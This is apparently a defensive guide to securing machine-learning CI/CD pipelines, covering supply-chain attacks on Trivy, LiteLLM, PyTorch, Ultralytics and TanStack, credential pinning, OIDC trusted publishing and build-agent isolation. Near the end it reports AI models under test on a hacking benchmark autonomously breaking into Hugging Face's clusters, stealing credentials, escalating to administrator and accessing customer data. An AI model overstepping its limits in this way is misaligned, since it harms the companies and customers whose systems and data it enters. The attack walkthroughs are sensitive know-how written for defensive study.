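In August 2026, the security company CloudSEK linked more than 2,500 organisations to the campaign. It used about 434,000 files obtained from confidential sources, which it believed the attackers had captured, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026). The strongest matches rely on build machine names and committers' email domains. They show whose system a file probably came from, but not whether anyone used a credential in it. CloudSEK warned against treating every listed organisation as compromised, in a statement quoted by CPO Magazine.

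SOCRadar examined 2,188 organisation records from this material and rated 56% of the matches as high confidence. In 95% of the records, the attackers had collected data before 24 March, when the LiteLLM packages appeared. The earliest record dates from 18:05 UTC on 19 March, 22 minutes after the attackers moved Trivy's tags. Most of the exposure therefore came from Trivy, although headlines usually name LiteLLM.

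GitGuardian found that 474 repositories in a sample of 30,353 had run the compromised `trivy-action`, as summarised in daily.dev's *The Team PCP Snowball Effect* (2026). This is better evidence that the malicious code ran than a company name in a stolen file, but it doesn't give a worldwide total.

The EU's security team, CERT-EU, concluded with high confidence that attackers had used the Trivy compromise to reach a European Commission cloud account and had taken about 92 GB of compressed data. The AI company Mercor confirmed that the LiteLLM attack had affected it. Hudson Rock's *From CI Pipeline to Ransomware & Breaches* reconstructs six intrusions in detail, but the routes it describes are largely inferred from the captured files.

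### PyTorch, tj-actions and actions-cool

In December 2022, PyTorch's nightly builds depended on `torchtriton`, a package hosted in the project's own package index. An attacker uploaded a different package to PyPI under the same name, and pip installed it instead of PyTorch's. Security researchers call this dependency confusion. For about five days, Linux users who installed the nightly build with pip received the attacker's package, which could send their environment variables and SSH keys to the attacker. PyTorch's maintainers renamed the dependency and reserved its new name on PyPI. The stable releases were unaffected.

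In March 2025, attackers moved the tags of `tj-actions/changed-files`, an action that lists the files a commit has changed, to malicious code. More than 23,000 repositories used the action. The malicious code copied secrets from the build agent's memory into the run's log, which anyone could read if the repository was public. Investigators traced the attack to `reviewdog/action-setup`, another action whose tag attackers had moved a few days earlier. The tj-actions project ran that action indirectly in its own pipeline and probably lost a token with write access that way.

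A similar attack on 18 May 2026 hit two actions from the actions-cool project, which help maintainers manage issues and comments. The attacker created one imposter commit for each tag, 53 for one action in 3 minutes and 16 seconds and 15 for the other in 39 seconds. Sharma (2026), in *actions-cool/issues-helper GitHub Action Compromised*, found that the code read secrets from the build agent's memory and sent them to an outside server. The Hacker News reports that a campaign against npm packages used the same server. After the attack, GitHub disabled access to the `issues-helper` repository, so even workflows that used a safe version would have needed a replacement.

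### Remove what the pipeline doesn't need

The inventory of jobs and credentials can help a team find outside code it no longer needs. Removing that code protects against every attack described here, whether the attacker moves a tag or uploads a new package. A project that had replaced the actions-cool components with its own short script would have been unaffected on 18 May, and projects that tested only against stable PyTorch would have avoided the malicious `torchtriton`. The team has to maintain any replacement script, which is reasonable for posting a comment but much less so for a vulnerability scanner.

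Some of the least visible third-party code is installed as a dependency of other packages. Hnyk found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed the malicious releases to be installed. Removing an unused AI framework may therefore remove LiteLLM too.

### Pin actions to full commit digests

Pinning an action means replacing its tag in the workflow file with the full 40-character hash of one commit. If an attacker later moves the tag, the workflow still runs the pinned commit. Pinning would have protected teams from the tj-actions, `trivy-action` and actions-cool attacks if they had already pinned a clean version. It would not have prevented the theft from LiteLLM, whose pipeline installed the scanner without using the action, or the PyTorch attack, which involved a package.

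The "Immutable" badge on GitHub's release page isn't an adequate substitute. GitHub displayed it beside the malicious Trivy tags, and Aqua Security suspects that the attackers moved the tags and then published immutable releases. If so, the immutable setting protected the malicious version from change.

A digest guarantees that the code stays the same, but not that it was safe when it was pinned. If a pull request replaces one digest with another, the reviewer sees only a trusted repository's name and 40 characters that don't show whether the code is safe. The new digest may point to an imposter commit, as it did for `actions/checkout` in Trivy's release workflow. Before approving the change, the reviewer should open the commit on GitHub, which shows a warning if it belongs to no branch, and compare it with the project's published release.

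### Check what a pinned action fetches

Pinning an action fixes its own files, but those files may download other code. An action can use another action or a container image by tag, or run a script that installs the latest version of a program. A workflow that pinned a clean commit of a scanning action but told it to install the latest Trivy could still have received version 0.69.4 on the evening of 19 March.

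Someone has to read the action's definition and scripts at the pinned commit to find anything it downloads. Many actions let the user set the version of the program they install, which handles the simplest case. If an action uses another action by tag, the team can choose a different one or keep its own copy with every reference pinned. A copy has to be updated by hand, so it makes most sense for the few actions that run in jobs with publishing or deployment credentials. For a large action with many dependencies, it may be easier to run it in a job that has no access to credentials or other sensitive data.

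### Lock packages with hashes

Python teams can get similar protection from a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package an application uses, including indirect dependencies. The installer rejects any file whose hash doesn't match. PyPI warns that the common command `pip freeze` doesn't produce a proper lock file, because it records versions without hashes.

A lock file made before 24 March would have kept both malicious LiteLLM versions out. Pinning exact versions without hashes would also have worked, as it did for the official container image. Hashes would have mattered more in the PyTorch attack, because the file on PyPI was not the one PyTorch had built. But people install nightly builds to get the newest code, so few were likely to have a lock file from the week before.

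Snyk points out that the malicious LiteLLM packages would have passed pip's hash check. This is true for a team that created or updated its lock file while the packages were available, because the lock file would have recorded the malicious file's hash as the correct one. Since the risk arises when the lock file is updated, a nightly job that updates it automatically removes most of the hash check's protection.

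Python lock files also don't cover software installed by other means, so the classifier team would have to separately pin the versions of its apt packages and the driver on its GPU machine.

### Delay new releases

Most malicious versions are removed quickly, so a team can avoid many of them by waiting before it installs new releases. For example, PyPI suggests setting the installer to ignore anything uploaded in the last three days. The table shows how long four malicious releases were available. Telnyx is a communications company whose Python package TeamPCP compromised three days after it compromised LiteLLM.

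| Malicious release | Time available |
|---|---|
| `torchtriton`, December 2022 | About 5 days |
| Trivy 0.69.4, March 2026 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Telnyx package, March 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes |

A one-day delay would have been enough for the three 2026 releases. For `torchtriton`, a three-day delay would have protected people only until the malicious package was three days old, so a week would have been safer.

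Delaying updates protects against moved tags only if the tool can determine when the tag moved. The forged Trivy commits carried dates that were years old, so a delay based on commit date would have accepted them immediately. PyPI itself records when packages are uploaded, so delays are much more reliable for packages.

Waiting three days to install new releases helps most where scanning is good. Researchers scan new uploads without installing them in a real pipeline, and reports from PyPI's trusted researchers triggered an automatic quarantine of the Telnyx package. But if everyone waited, malware might survive longer before anyone noticed it. In the LiteLLM attack, for example, a user found the malware because a computer crashed.

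### When a security fix can't wait

Pins, lock files and update delays can keep a vulnerable version in use after a fix is available. A team that pins everything and never updates the pins may be less safe than one that uses tags.

Update tools such as Dependabot and Renovate solve part of the problem by proposing new versions as pull requests. By default, both skip the waiting period for security updates. LangWatch's *A note on the LiteLLM vulnerability* (2026) describes how a company that makes software for testing AI agents pinned all its actions after the attack and set Dependabot to flag updates. Someone still has to review the updates, because a tool that can merge its own pull requests immediately might replace a good digest with the one behind a tag that an attacker has just moved.

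How long the team waits to install a fix should depend on who can exploit the flaw. The classifier team's serving code handles requests from outside, so a fix for a serious flaw there may need to go out the same day. A flaw in the action that formats test results is usually much harder for an outsider to exploit, so the fix can wait a week. For an urgent fix, the team can lift the delay for one named version and keep it for everything else.

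### Run scanners without publishing credentials

Scanners should run in a job that can read the code or image but can't publish anything. After the March attack, LiteLLM began dividing its pipeline into four isolated environments for unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing. This separation would have prevented the theft if the PyPI token leaked from the scanning job, but not if it came from a developer's computer.

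If `trivy-action` and tj-actions had run in a separate job, the malicious code would still have run, but with access to fewer credentials. The actions-cool components needed a token that could edit issues, so an attacker could still have misused that token until it expired. Separation limits the damage even when a malicious version is too new for anyone to recognise or has been in the lock file from the start.

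The team has to assign each secret only to the job that needs it and run the scan on a different build agent from the upload. A separate scan job doesn't protect the secrets if the CI/CD service gives every job the same ones, as in LiteLLM's shared environment. The classifier team's scanner might need a registry key that can only read images. The publishing job should install as few packages as possible, because a malicious startup file in one of them could still steal its token.

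The extra jobs take time to start and have to pass large images between them, but this overhead matters little for a nightly run. They also don't protect the publishing job from a malicious change in the project's own source or release process. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged that its pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version of the package in October 2026, despite the changes it had made after March.

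## Replacing stored secrets with short-lived tokens

Running the scanner in a separate job keeps the classifier team's registry key away from it, but the key is still stored in the CI/CD service's settings all day for an upload that takes a few minutes each night. With OIDC, the upload job could get a new, short-lived credential each night instead.

### How a stored secret leaks from a job

CI/CD services encrypt stored secrets, but a registry accepts only the decrypted value, so the build agent has to receive it in readable form. The job usually keeps it in an environment variable, a named setting that a program passes to every program it starts. A malicious package in the job can read it there. Clearing the variable after use offers limited protection, because the build agent's own software can still hold the value in memory, where the Trivy malware looked.

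Some tools read credentials from a file instead, and that file can stay on the GPU machine's disk or end up inside an artifact. In June 2024, PyPI learned that a container image, public since March 2023, contained a GitHub token belonging to Ee Durbin, one of PyPI's administrators. The token gave administrator access to the repositories of PyPI and the Python language. It was in a compiled Python file, where a search of the source code could easily miss it. Durbin revoked the token and found no sign of misuse.

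Gheist got past log masking by changing the encoding of the secrets. An ordinary tool can accidentally leak a key into the logs the same way when it prints its settings in a different encoding after an error.

The GhostAction workflows searched the Git history for keys that developers had deleted from the code. Rewriting the history may not help, because other people may already have copies. GitGuardian, for example, archives public commits, including ones their authors have since deleted. Once a key has been in a public commit, the only safe response is to revoke it.

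### The exchange, step by step

OIDC replaces the stored key with a signed statement about the job that is running:

1. The job requests an identity token from the CI/CD service. On GitHub, the workflow must first give the job a permission called `id-token: write`.
2. The service issues the token and signs it. The token contains claims, which are facts about the run, such as its repository, branch and workflow. Changing any claim would invalidate the signature.
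3. The job sends the token to the receiving service, such as a registry.
4. The registry checks the signature against the CI/CD service's public keys. It checks that the token is still valid and names this registry as its audience (the service meant to receive it), then compares the other claims with a rule that the team wrote in advance.
5. If everything matches, the registry issues its own short-lived credential, and the job uses it to upload.

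The team stores no secrets between runs that a thief could copy, and it doesn't have to write much code. *Trusted publishing* (2023), by Trail of Bits, the security company that helped build the feature for PyPI, estimates that 99% of publishers can let PyPI's official upload action handle the token exchange.

Anyone who intercepts an identity token can make the exchange in the job's place until the token expires. PyPI reduces this risk by recording each token's serial number to prevent reuse. According to a copy of PyPI's April 2026 audit post on API Evangelist, auditors found that this record could expire slightly before PyPI stopped accepting the token.

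### A rule that accepts only the upload job

The table shows the main claims for three of the classifier team's jobs, assuming that the team has created a GitHub environment called `registry-upload` and that only the upload job uses it.

| Claim | Upload job, nightly run | Packaging job, nightly run | Test job, pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | GitHub | GitHub | GitHub |
| Audience | The registry | Whatever the job requests | Whatever the job requests |
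| Repository | `shop/classifier` | `shop/classifier` | `shop/classifier` |
| Branch | `main` | `main` | Temporary merge of the pull request |
| Workflow file | `nightly.yml` | `nightly.yml` | `nightly.yml` |
| Event | Schedule | Schedule | Pull request |
| Environment | `registry-upload` | None | None |
| Expiry | Minutes after issue | Minutes after issue | Minutes after issue |

The registry should issue an upload credential only if the token is unexpired and every other claim matches the upload job's column. The environment claim matters most because all six jobs are in one workflow file. A rule that checked only the repository, branch and workflow would also accept a token from the packaging job, even if a malicious package installed by that job had requested it. Checking the audience doesn't distinguish the jobs, because a GitHub job with permission to request a token can choose any audience.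 The audience check mainly stops a service that receives a job's token from using it to log in to another service.

The team should also give `id-token: write` only to the upload job and restrict the environment to jobs from the main branch. If the registry requires the scheduled event, it will reject an urgent fix that an engineer uploads by hand.

Many cloud rules check only a token's audience and its subject, a claim that combines several values. GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* explains that the default subject includes the branch only if the job has no environment. A team that checks the subject for the `registry-upload` environment therefore relies on that environment's settings to keep other branches out. On GitLab, the claims identify the top-level pipeline but not the job that requested the token, so a separate project for publishing may be worth setting up.

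Loose cloud rules are common. BoostSecurity's *Sleeper Squats* describes rules that end in a wildcard and so accept any branch of a repository, or even any repository in an organisation. With an organisation-wide rule, an attacker who compromises an abandoned test project can log in as the production pipeline.

A precise rule can also fail if it relies on names. If a company deletes its GitHub organisation and someone else registers the name, the new owner's jobs can produce the same subject as the old owner's. GitHub (2026) responded by adding permanent ID numbers to the subject for repositories created, renamed or transferred after 15 July 2026. Other repositories have to opt in.

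GitHub's first attempt joined the name and number with a hyphen. Organisation names can also contain hyphens, so an attacker could register a name that matched a victim's future subject. GitHub withdrew the feature after about a day and later brought it back with an @ sign, which names can't contain. BoostSecurity found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw. A team that opts in has to update its cloud rules to match, or its deployments may stop working.

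### What the registries offer

PyPI introduced trusted publishing in 2023. A project's owner registers a repository and workflow, and optionally an environment. A matching job gets a token that expires within 15 minutes and can upload only to projects that registered that workflow. PyPI also checks the repository owner's numeric ID on GitHub, so someone who takes over an abandoned username can't publish. PyPI checks the environment only if the project's owner enters it on PyPI as well as in the workflow.

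The share of files uploaded to PyPI through Trusted Publishing rose from about 10% in February 2024 to over 25% in October 2025, according to *Trusted Publishing is popular, now for GitLab Self-Managed and Organizations* (2025). Some projects can't easily switch. Larson (2026) listed CircleCI support as still under review in June 2026 slides titled *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)*. LiteLLM says it lost its PyPI token on CircleCI, so it would probably have had to move its uploads to another service before it could use Trusted Publishing.

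The npm registry followed in July 2025 and now accepts jobs from GitHub, GitLab and CircleCI. According to npm's *Trusted publishers*, the registry doesn't yet support build agents that a company runs itself. A new registration expires unless the workflow publishes successfully within two days. When it does, npm ties the registration to the repository's permanent identity.

Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026) announced a newer equivalent for models on 8 June. The token lasts 60 minutes and can write to a single repository, such as a model or dataset. Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers* recommends restricting the rule by repository, branch and workflow, and wildcards aren't allowed. If the classifier team used only those three claims, it would need to move the upload into a separate workflow file. Hugging Face also offers a read-only token for gated models, which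 require permission to download, but it can't read private models.

Amazon SageMaker, Google's Vertex AI and Azure Machine Learning control access to their model registries through their clouds' general identity systems. A job can exchange its GitHub token for a temporary cloud login, and the login's role determines whether the job can register a model or delete the registry. Rule syntax differs between the clouds, but all three can match the same GitHub subject. GitHub warns that the rule must contain at least one condition, or untrusted repositories could request access too.

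### Ultralytics, December 2024

Ultralytics is a Python library for detecting and classifying objects in images, and the classifier team may well use it. The project had adopted trusted publishing by December 2024, when an attacker published two pairs of malicious releases in four days.

The attacker got in through a script injection. On 4 December, they opened two pull requests from branches whose names contained shell commands, and a `pull_request_target` workflow ran the commands. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, had reported the same kind of flaw in one of Ultralytics' own actions that August. The project fixed it the same day but reintroduced it ten days later, according to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024).

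GitGuardian's *The Ultralytics Supply Chain Attack* describes a script that the company recovered from its archive after the attacker deleted it. The script searched the build agent's memory for credentials to the build cache. The attacker then poisoned the cache, and the project's next release build added a cryptocurrency miner to the package.

The project's normal workflow uploaded that package, version 8.3.41, at 20:51 UTC. PyPI's trusted-publishing check worked correctly, because the request came from the registered workflow. Within three hours, a user of Google Colab, a service for running Python in the browser, reported that Google had blocked their account for mining cryptocurrency. The release stayed up for about 12 hours. Soon afterwards Glenn Jocher, who runs Ultralytics, started another release, 8.3.42, which also contained the miner and stayed up for an hour.

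The project then published two clean versions. Early on 7 December, about 36 hours after the removal of 8.3.42, the attacker uploaded versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 to PyPI without using the project's workflow. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) found that the attacker had used an API token that nobody had revoked. The token was still available to the GitHub workflow, possibly left over from before the project adopted trusted publishing. Each version stayed up for roughly eight hours.

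Version 8.3.45 of the Ultralytics package collected other people's secrets. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024), in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, recovered 196 of the requests it sent to the attacker, which arrived within about 90 seconds. GitHub Actions jobs sent 94 of them. Many contained all of a job's environment variables, so a forgotten token in one project exposed the stored secrets of others. The attacker's free collection service kept only the first 100 requests at each of two addresses, so the real total was probably much higher.

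Jocher described the attack as sophisticated and said it had bypassed PyPI's provenance signing. *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024) reports that William Woodruff of Trail of Bits disagreed on both points. The first two releases had valid attestations, and their signed times and source commits helped investigators trace the attack to the cache. The second two had no attestations, which helped show that they had come by another route.

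Revoking the old token would probably have prevented the second pair of releases, but not the first, because the attacker had changed what the trusted workflow built. PyPI considered automatically revoking unused tokens once a project publishes through its workflow, but some projects need tokens for platforms that trusted publishing doesn't cover.

### Mistral, May 2026

The model developer Mistral had a similar problem 17 months later. At about 00:05 UTC on 12 May 2026, someone uploaded version 2.4.6 of `mistralai`, Mistral's Python library for calling its models. Importing this version on Linux downloaded malware that collected credentials. The release was on PyPI for around three hours.

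Mistral's repository had no tag, commit or workflow run for version 2.4.6 of its mistralai package. GitLab's *Malicious dropper in mistralai 2.4.6 PyPI package* (2026) concludes that the upload bypassed the project's normal release pipeline, which uses trusted publishing. Mistral (2026) blamed a worm that had spread through TanStack, a set of JavaScript packages, and found that an affected developer's device was involved.

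Mistral's advisory doesn't identify the credential. A PyPI token saved on the developer's computer would fit the evidence, but so would a stolen login session. Ultralytics had left its token where the pipeline could access it, whereas a search for old keys in Mistral's pipeline secrets might have found nothing.

In both cases, the project had added a safer way to publish while PyPI continued to accept an older one. npm also accepts both by default, but a package's owner can select a setting that refuses tokens altogether. Mozilla.ai was stricter with its Python package any-llm. None of the maintainers holds a PyPI token, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026), which removes the kind of token that the Ultralytics attacker used. A thief with a developer's GitHub account might still be able to change the code or workflow that publishes the package, so the paper goes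 too far in claiming that a compromised developer account can't publish a malicious package.

### Moving the classifier's pipeline

The team should start looking for old keys in the services that issued them. A registry's list of active tokens includes keys that nobody remembers creating, while the CI/CD settings show only the keys someone stored there. The team should also check developers' computers, home directories on the GPU machine, old container images and the Git history.

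| Credential | Replacement | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Registry key | Token for the upload job through OIDC | Copies on developers' computers |
| Storage key | Temporary cloud login for each job | Training may outlast the login |
| Administrator key | Restricted deployment identity | Someone must first work out what deployment needs |
| Model-service key | Often none | The provider may accept only stored keys |

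It makes sense to replace one key at a time, starting with the registry key, because only one job uses it and a mistake would just delay an upload. The administrator key is more dangerous, but replacing it safely takes longer because the team first has to write a trust policy and a permission policy.

An upload can succeed even if the new method doesn't work, because npm's command-line tool tries OIDC first and then falls back to a stored token. A mistake in the new rule could therefore go unnoticed for months. To test the new method, the team has to remove the stored token from the job and run it again.

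Next, someone has to revoke the key at the service that issued it. Deleting it from GitHub's settings removes only the team's copy, and a stolen copy would still work. For npm packages, the team should also turn on the setting that disallows tokens.

The last step is to try the old key and confirm that the service rejects it. GitHub doesn't show the value of a stored secret, so the easiest test is to run a small job that uses the key before deleting the stored copy. The job should attempt something that requires the key, since a public registry lists its packages even without one.

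Training can run for many hours, but a Hugging Face token lasts only 60 minutes from the exchange, and the job can't renew it. A job that requests a token at 1 a.m. and finishes training at 6 a.m. will fail to upload its weights. The job should request the token after training, which also keeps upload credentials off the machine while the training code runs.

### Secrets that have to stay

Some services still require stored keys. The classifier team may have no alternative to a stored key for its model service. A package that depends on private npm packages also needs a token to download them, because npm's trusted publishing covers uploads but not installs.

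Such a key should allow only one task. npm's granular tokens can be limited to particular packages, to read-only access, and to a range of network addresses. The address limit suits the team's own GPU machine better than rented build agents, which have changing addresses and are shared with other customers. A token that only installs packages should be read-only, and the workflow should pass it only to the install step. The model-service key should be stored in an environment that only the data-processing job uses, and it should have a spending limit set at the provider.

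An expiry date helps most with tokens that people forget. GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025) announced the end of npm's older tokens and a 90-day maximum for new ones that can publish. Ninety days gives a thief plenty of time to use a stolen token, but the limit would eventually disable a forgotten one like the one at Ultralytics. Somebody has to replace the token every three months, and it is tempting to give the new one broader access so that nothing breaks.

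A stored key also shouldn't be able to create other keys. Until July 2026, a thief with certain npm tokens could keep access after the owner revoked the original by creating new tokens or adding a maintainer. GitHub has since required a person to confirm such changes with two-factor authentication (*Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens*, 2026).

### What a short life does not prevent

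An attacker with a 15-minute token has enough time to publish a malicious package, which remains available after the token expires. An hour's access to storage may be enough to copy the classifier's weights. Short-lived tokens therefore help most against attackers who find a credential after the job has ended, whether in a log, in an old image or on a stolen laptop.

Short-lived tokens do much less against malicious code inside the job. In May 2026, attackers took an OIDC token from a build agent's memory at TanStack, although GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) had said that npm's trusted publishing credentials "cannot be exfiltrated or reused". PyPI's *Security model and considerations* is more cautious and advises projects to treat a trusted publisher as if it were an API token. It recommends a publishing job with only two steps, which fetch the finished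 files from a separate build job and upload them. This keeps build tools away from the token, but it doesn't help if the build has already produced a malicious file, as happened at Ultralytics.

Anyone who can change the trusted workflow can also publish through it. By default, that includes everyone who can commit to the repository without review. A project can require a named person to approve each job that uses the publishing environment, but then someone has to be available for every release.

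Trusted publishers can be forgotten too. PyPI attaches them to the project, so a registration remains after the maintainer who created it leaves. If that maintainer registered a personal repository for testing, that repository can still upload packages years later, and no list of stored secrets will include the registration.

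## Isolating build agents

Even if a publishing token expires after 15 minutes, other programs on the build agent may be able to read it during that time. On an ephemeral agent, those programs all belong to the same job, but on the classifier team's GPU machine, they may include one that a job left behind last week.

### What a reused machine keeps

GitHub's standard checkout action cleans the repository folder before each job but leaves the rest of the disk alone. A job can save a file in the home directory, replace a program that later jobs use, or start a background process that keeps running after the job ends. Installed packages, container images and downloaded models also remain, which is much of the reason for reusing the machine between jobs. A job with administrator rights might also tamper with the GPU's firmware, which wiping the disk wouldn't repair.

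*One Supply Chain Attack to Rule Them All*, by Khan (writing as adnanthekhan), describes a July 2023 test on GitHub itself. Khan got code onto reused machines that GitHub's own repository used to build images for the build agents it rents out. On a Linux machine, Khan mistakenly installed the software in the repository folder, and the next scheduled build's cleanup removed it. Khan still had access to one machine for five days, and GitHub paid a $20,000 reward for the report.

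Reused agents are common partly because GitHub's standard instructions for adding a machine create one by default. A team can usually identify them from its run logs, which show the same machine name across runs and a download step that cleans an existing copy of the repository. Ephemeral agents tend to have random names and start without a copy of the repository.

Machine-learning teams have reasons to reuse machines beyond the price of GPUs and the time it takes to copy a dataset. A library that supports chips from several makers needs a machine with each, and a rental service may not offer the right ones. Speed tests are comparable only if the hardware stays the same. PyTorch's reused agents in 2023 included an ARM machine, one labelled "benchmark", and several whose names referred to ROCm, AMD's software for computing on GPUs.

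### From a typo to PyTorch's release keys

John Stawinski and Adnan Khan attacked PyTorch's build agents in the summer of 2023 to show the project's maintainers what a criminal could do. PyTorch's public repository had more than 70 workflows. The researchers learned from its logs that some workflows ran on reused agents, and from old pull requests that changes from previous contributors ran without approval. They found a typo in a documentation file and submitted a correction. Once a maintainer merged it, the researchers counted as previous contributors.

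The researchers then opened a pull request that changed a workflow to run their script on three of the agents. They marked it as a draft, so the maintainers were not notified. The script installed a second copy of GitHub's own agent software and connected it to a private organisation that the researchers controlled. A firewall that let the first copy reach GitHub would also let the second one through, and security software was unlikely to flag a program that was already on the machine. The researchers now had administrator access that continued after their workflow job ended.

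Next, the researchers waited for one of PyTorch's ordinary jobs to start on the same machine. The download component saved that job's repository token in a settings file, where they read it. The token gave them write access to the repository. They used it to delete the logs of their own runs and to change the title of a PyTorch release as proof of access. They could have added a malicious file to the release instead.

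The researchers most wanted the secrets used by a weekly workflow that ran on GitHub-hosted machines, which they had not compromised. A job's token can't edit a workflow file, but this workflow called a script in another folder, which the token could edit. The researchers changed the script on a new branch and used a stolen token to start the workflow there. The script printed two personal access tokens to the log in encrypted form, and the researchers then deleted the log.

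Those two tokens gave access to more than 93 repositories, some private, with administrator rights over several. The researchers believed they could have used PyTorch's automated accounts to propose, approve and merge a change to the protected main branch, but they didn't try. They repeated the attack to get AWS keys for uploading PyTorch releases and confirmed that the keys gave write access to the release storage, but they didn't know who downloaded releases from it.

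Ephemeral agents would have stopped this attack early, because the researchers' software would have been deleted with the machine before any privileged job arrived. Later in the attack, a restricted environment would have blocked a job on a new branch from getting the weekly workflow's secrets.

Stawinski and Khan reported the problem to Meta on 9 August 2023. Meta considered it fixed by October, but the researchers disagreed. PyTorch decided against requiring approval for every outside contributor and added other controls instead. The researchers hadn't studied those controls closely enough to judge them, so it is unclear from their account whether PyTorch still reuses its agents.

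### TanStack: clean machines, poisoned cache

TanStack's release jobs ran on GitHub-hosted agents, which start clean for each job. In May 2026, an attacker still moved from one job to another through the build cache.

GitHub stores cached files outside the agents, with each bundle under a key that the workflow usually calculates from its lock file. When a later job requests that key, GitHub unpacks the files onto the new machine. Every branch can read what the default branch has saved, but only a rerun of the same pull request can read what an ordinary pull request has saved. However, `pull_request_target` jobs run in the context of the default branch, and at that time they could also save files to that branch's cache, as trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted* explains.

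On 11 May, an attacker opened a pull request to TanStack from a fork. To measure package sizes, TanStack's `pull_request_target` workflow downloaded and built the attacker's code. (GitHub's June change to the download component blocks this by default.) The code saved a poisoned copy of the folder where pnpm, a JavaScript package installer, keeps its downloads, under the exact key that the release workflow would later request. SafeDep's *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target* reports that the attacker then changed the branch to match TanStack's main branch, so that the pull request showed no changes, and deleted the attacking branch.

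Hours later, the release workflow started normally and restored the poisoned files. The malicious code searched the agent software's memory, found the job's OIDC token and used it to publish directly to npm, bypassing the workflow's own publishing step. Both runs that published malware ended in failure, but by then the packages were already on npm.

TanStack's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), lists 84 malicious versions, two for each of 42 packages, published between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC. Anyone who installed one ran a program that collected cloud credentials, npm and GitHub tokens, and SSH keys. The program also looked for packages the victim maintained and republished them with the same malware. Outsiders detected the attack within roughly 20 minutes, but the worm went on to infect more than 170 packages. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was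 one of the companies hit (*Post incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident*).

The malicious packages had valid provenance because TanStack's real workflow had run. The SLSA project argues that the build service behind that provenance did not meet SLSA's Build Level 3. The attack broke all three of that level's isolation rules, which prohibit a build from planting false entries in a cache that another build uses, reading the build service's own secrets, or influencing the environment of a later build.

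The cache rule matters most here. A separate publishing job would have kept the OIDC token away from the poisoned files, but the malicious code could still have altered the packages during the build, as happened at Ultralytics.

### Hugging Face: a dataset that ran code

Data-processing machines need the same isolation as build agents, since they also handle outsiders' files while holding credentials. Hugging Face processes datasets in containers on Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across a group of machines called a cluster. Each machine is a node, and the containers run in units called pods.

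In the July 2026 breach, an intruder used a malicious dataset to get from one of these workers into several internal clusters. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described the intruder as an autonomous AI agent running on an unknown model.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) identified the models as its own, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had been testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, with their usual refusals reduced, and the models had inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers. OpenAI investigated its own systems and accepted responsibility, so the attribution does not rest only on Hugging Face's logs. On 26 August, OpenAI and two independent research groups published technical reports on the incident (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging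 Face*).

Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. It corrects the first disclosure, which described both ways in as code execution. In the later account, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes at length, the first was only a file read. The dataset's settings pointed to files on the worker's own disk, and the worker returned their contents, including its secrets and source code. Hugging Face's list of permitted web addresses didn't cover local paths. Only the second way in, through a template in the settings, let the models run code.

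noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarises what came next. From inside a pod, the models queried the cloud's metadata service, an internal address where a machine can look up facts about itself and collect temporary credentials for its role. With the node's credentials, they could request new tokens for other services in the cluster. They also created a pod with access to a node's entire disk, which made them administrator of that node, and spread to eleven nodes.

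The models gained the most access through a configuration mistake. One stolen credential belonged to a connector that several clusters shared, and someone had wrongly added the connector's account to Kubernetes' most powerful administrator group. This gave the models full control of those clusters. They also obtained a signing key that let them create valid identity tokens, so even a very short token lifetime would not have kept them out.

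Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the models' actions between 9 and 13 July. The models had write access to source code, but the company found no unauthorised commits or workflow changes, and its published packages and images matched their expected digests. It found that the models had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking benchmarks. Help Net Security had reported that the models took three partial datasets. The counts may differ because a program can open a dataset without copying it.

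A clean worker for each dataset would have limited what the models could leave behind. But the models escaped using credentials accessible from a single pod, so the pod's permissions mattered more than its lifetime.

### Choosing an agent

| Type of agent | Isolation between jobs | GPU support | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted by the CI/CD service | Strong: a new virtual machine for each job | Only what the service offers | By the minute, nothing when idle |
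| Persistent, run by the team | Weak: files and processes survive | Anything the team can install | The same whether busy or idle |
| Ephemeral container on the team's machine | Moderate: new files, but the host's kernel | Good, using the host's GPU and driver | Little more than a persistent agent |
| Ephemeral virtual machine | Strong, if its disks are new too | Good in the cloud, harder on the team's own machine | By the hour in the cloud, including set-up time |

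A virtual machine runs its own operating system, while containers share the kernel, the core of the host's operating system. A flaw in the kernel or the GPU driver could therefore let a malicious job escape its container. A job can escape more easily through broad permissions than through such a flaw, as the Hugging Face pod with access to a node's disk shows. Jobs that build container images are a common source of this problem because some teams let them control the host's container software, which effectively gives them control of the host.

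Calling a build agent "ephemeral" can mislead, because its storage may outlast it. If each new container mounts the same writable folder of training data, a malicious job can leave a file there for the next one. Each new agent needs either new storage or read-only access to shared storage.

Rented GPUs may cost less than teams expect. Suppose the classifier team trains for five hours a night, 30 nights a month, and a virtual machine with a suitable GPU costs $2 an hour. (This is a round number for illustration, and real prices vary widely by GPU and provider.) Creating a new machine and copying the photographs to it adds half an hour each night.

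| Option | Calculation | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| New virtual machine each night | 165 hours × $2 | $330 |
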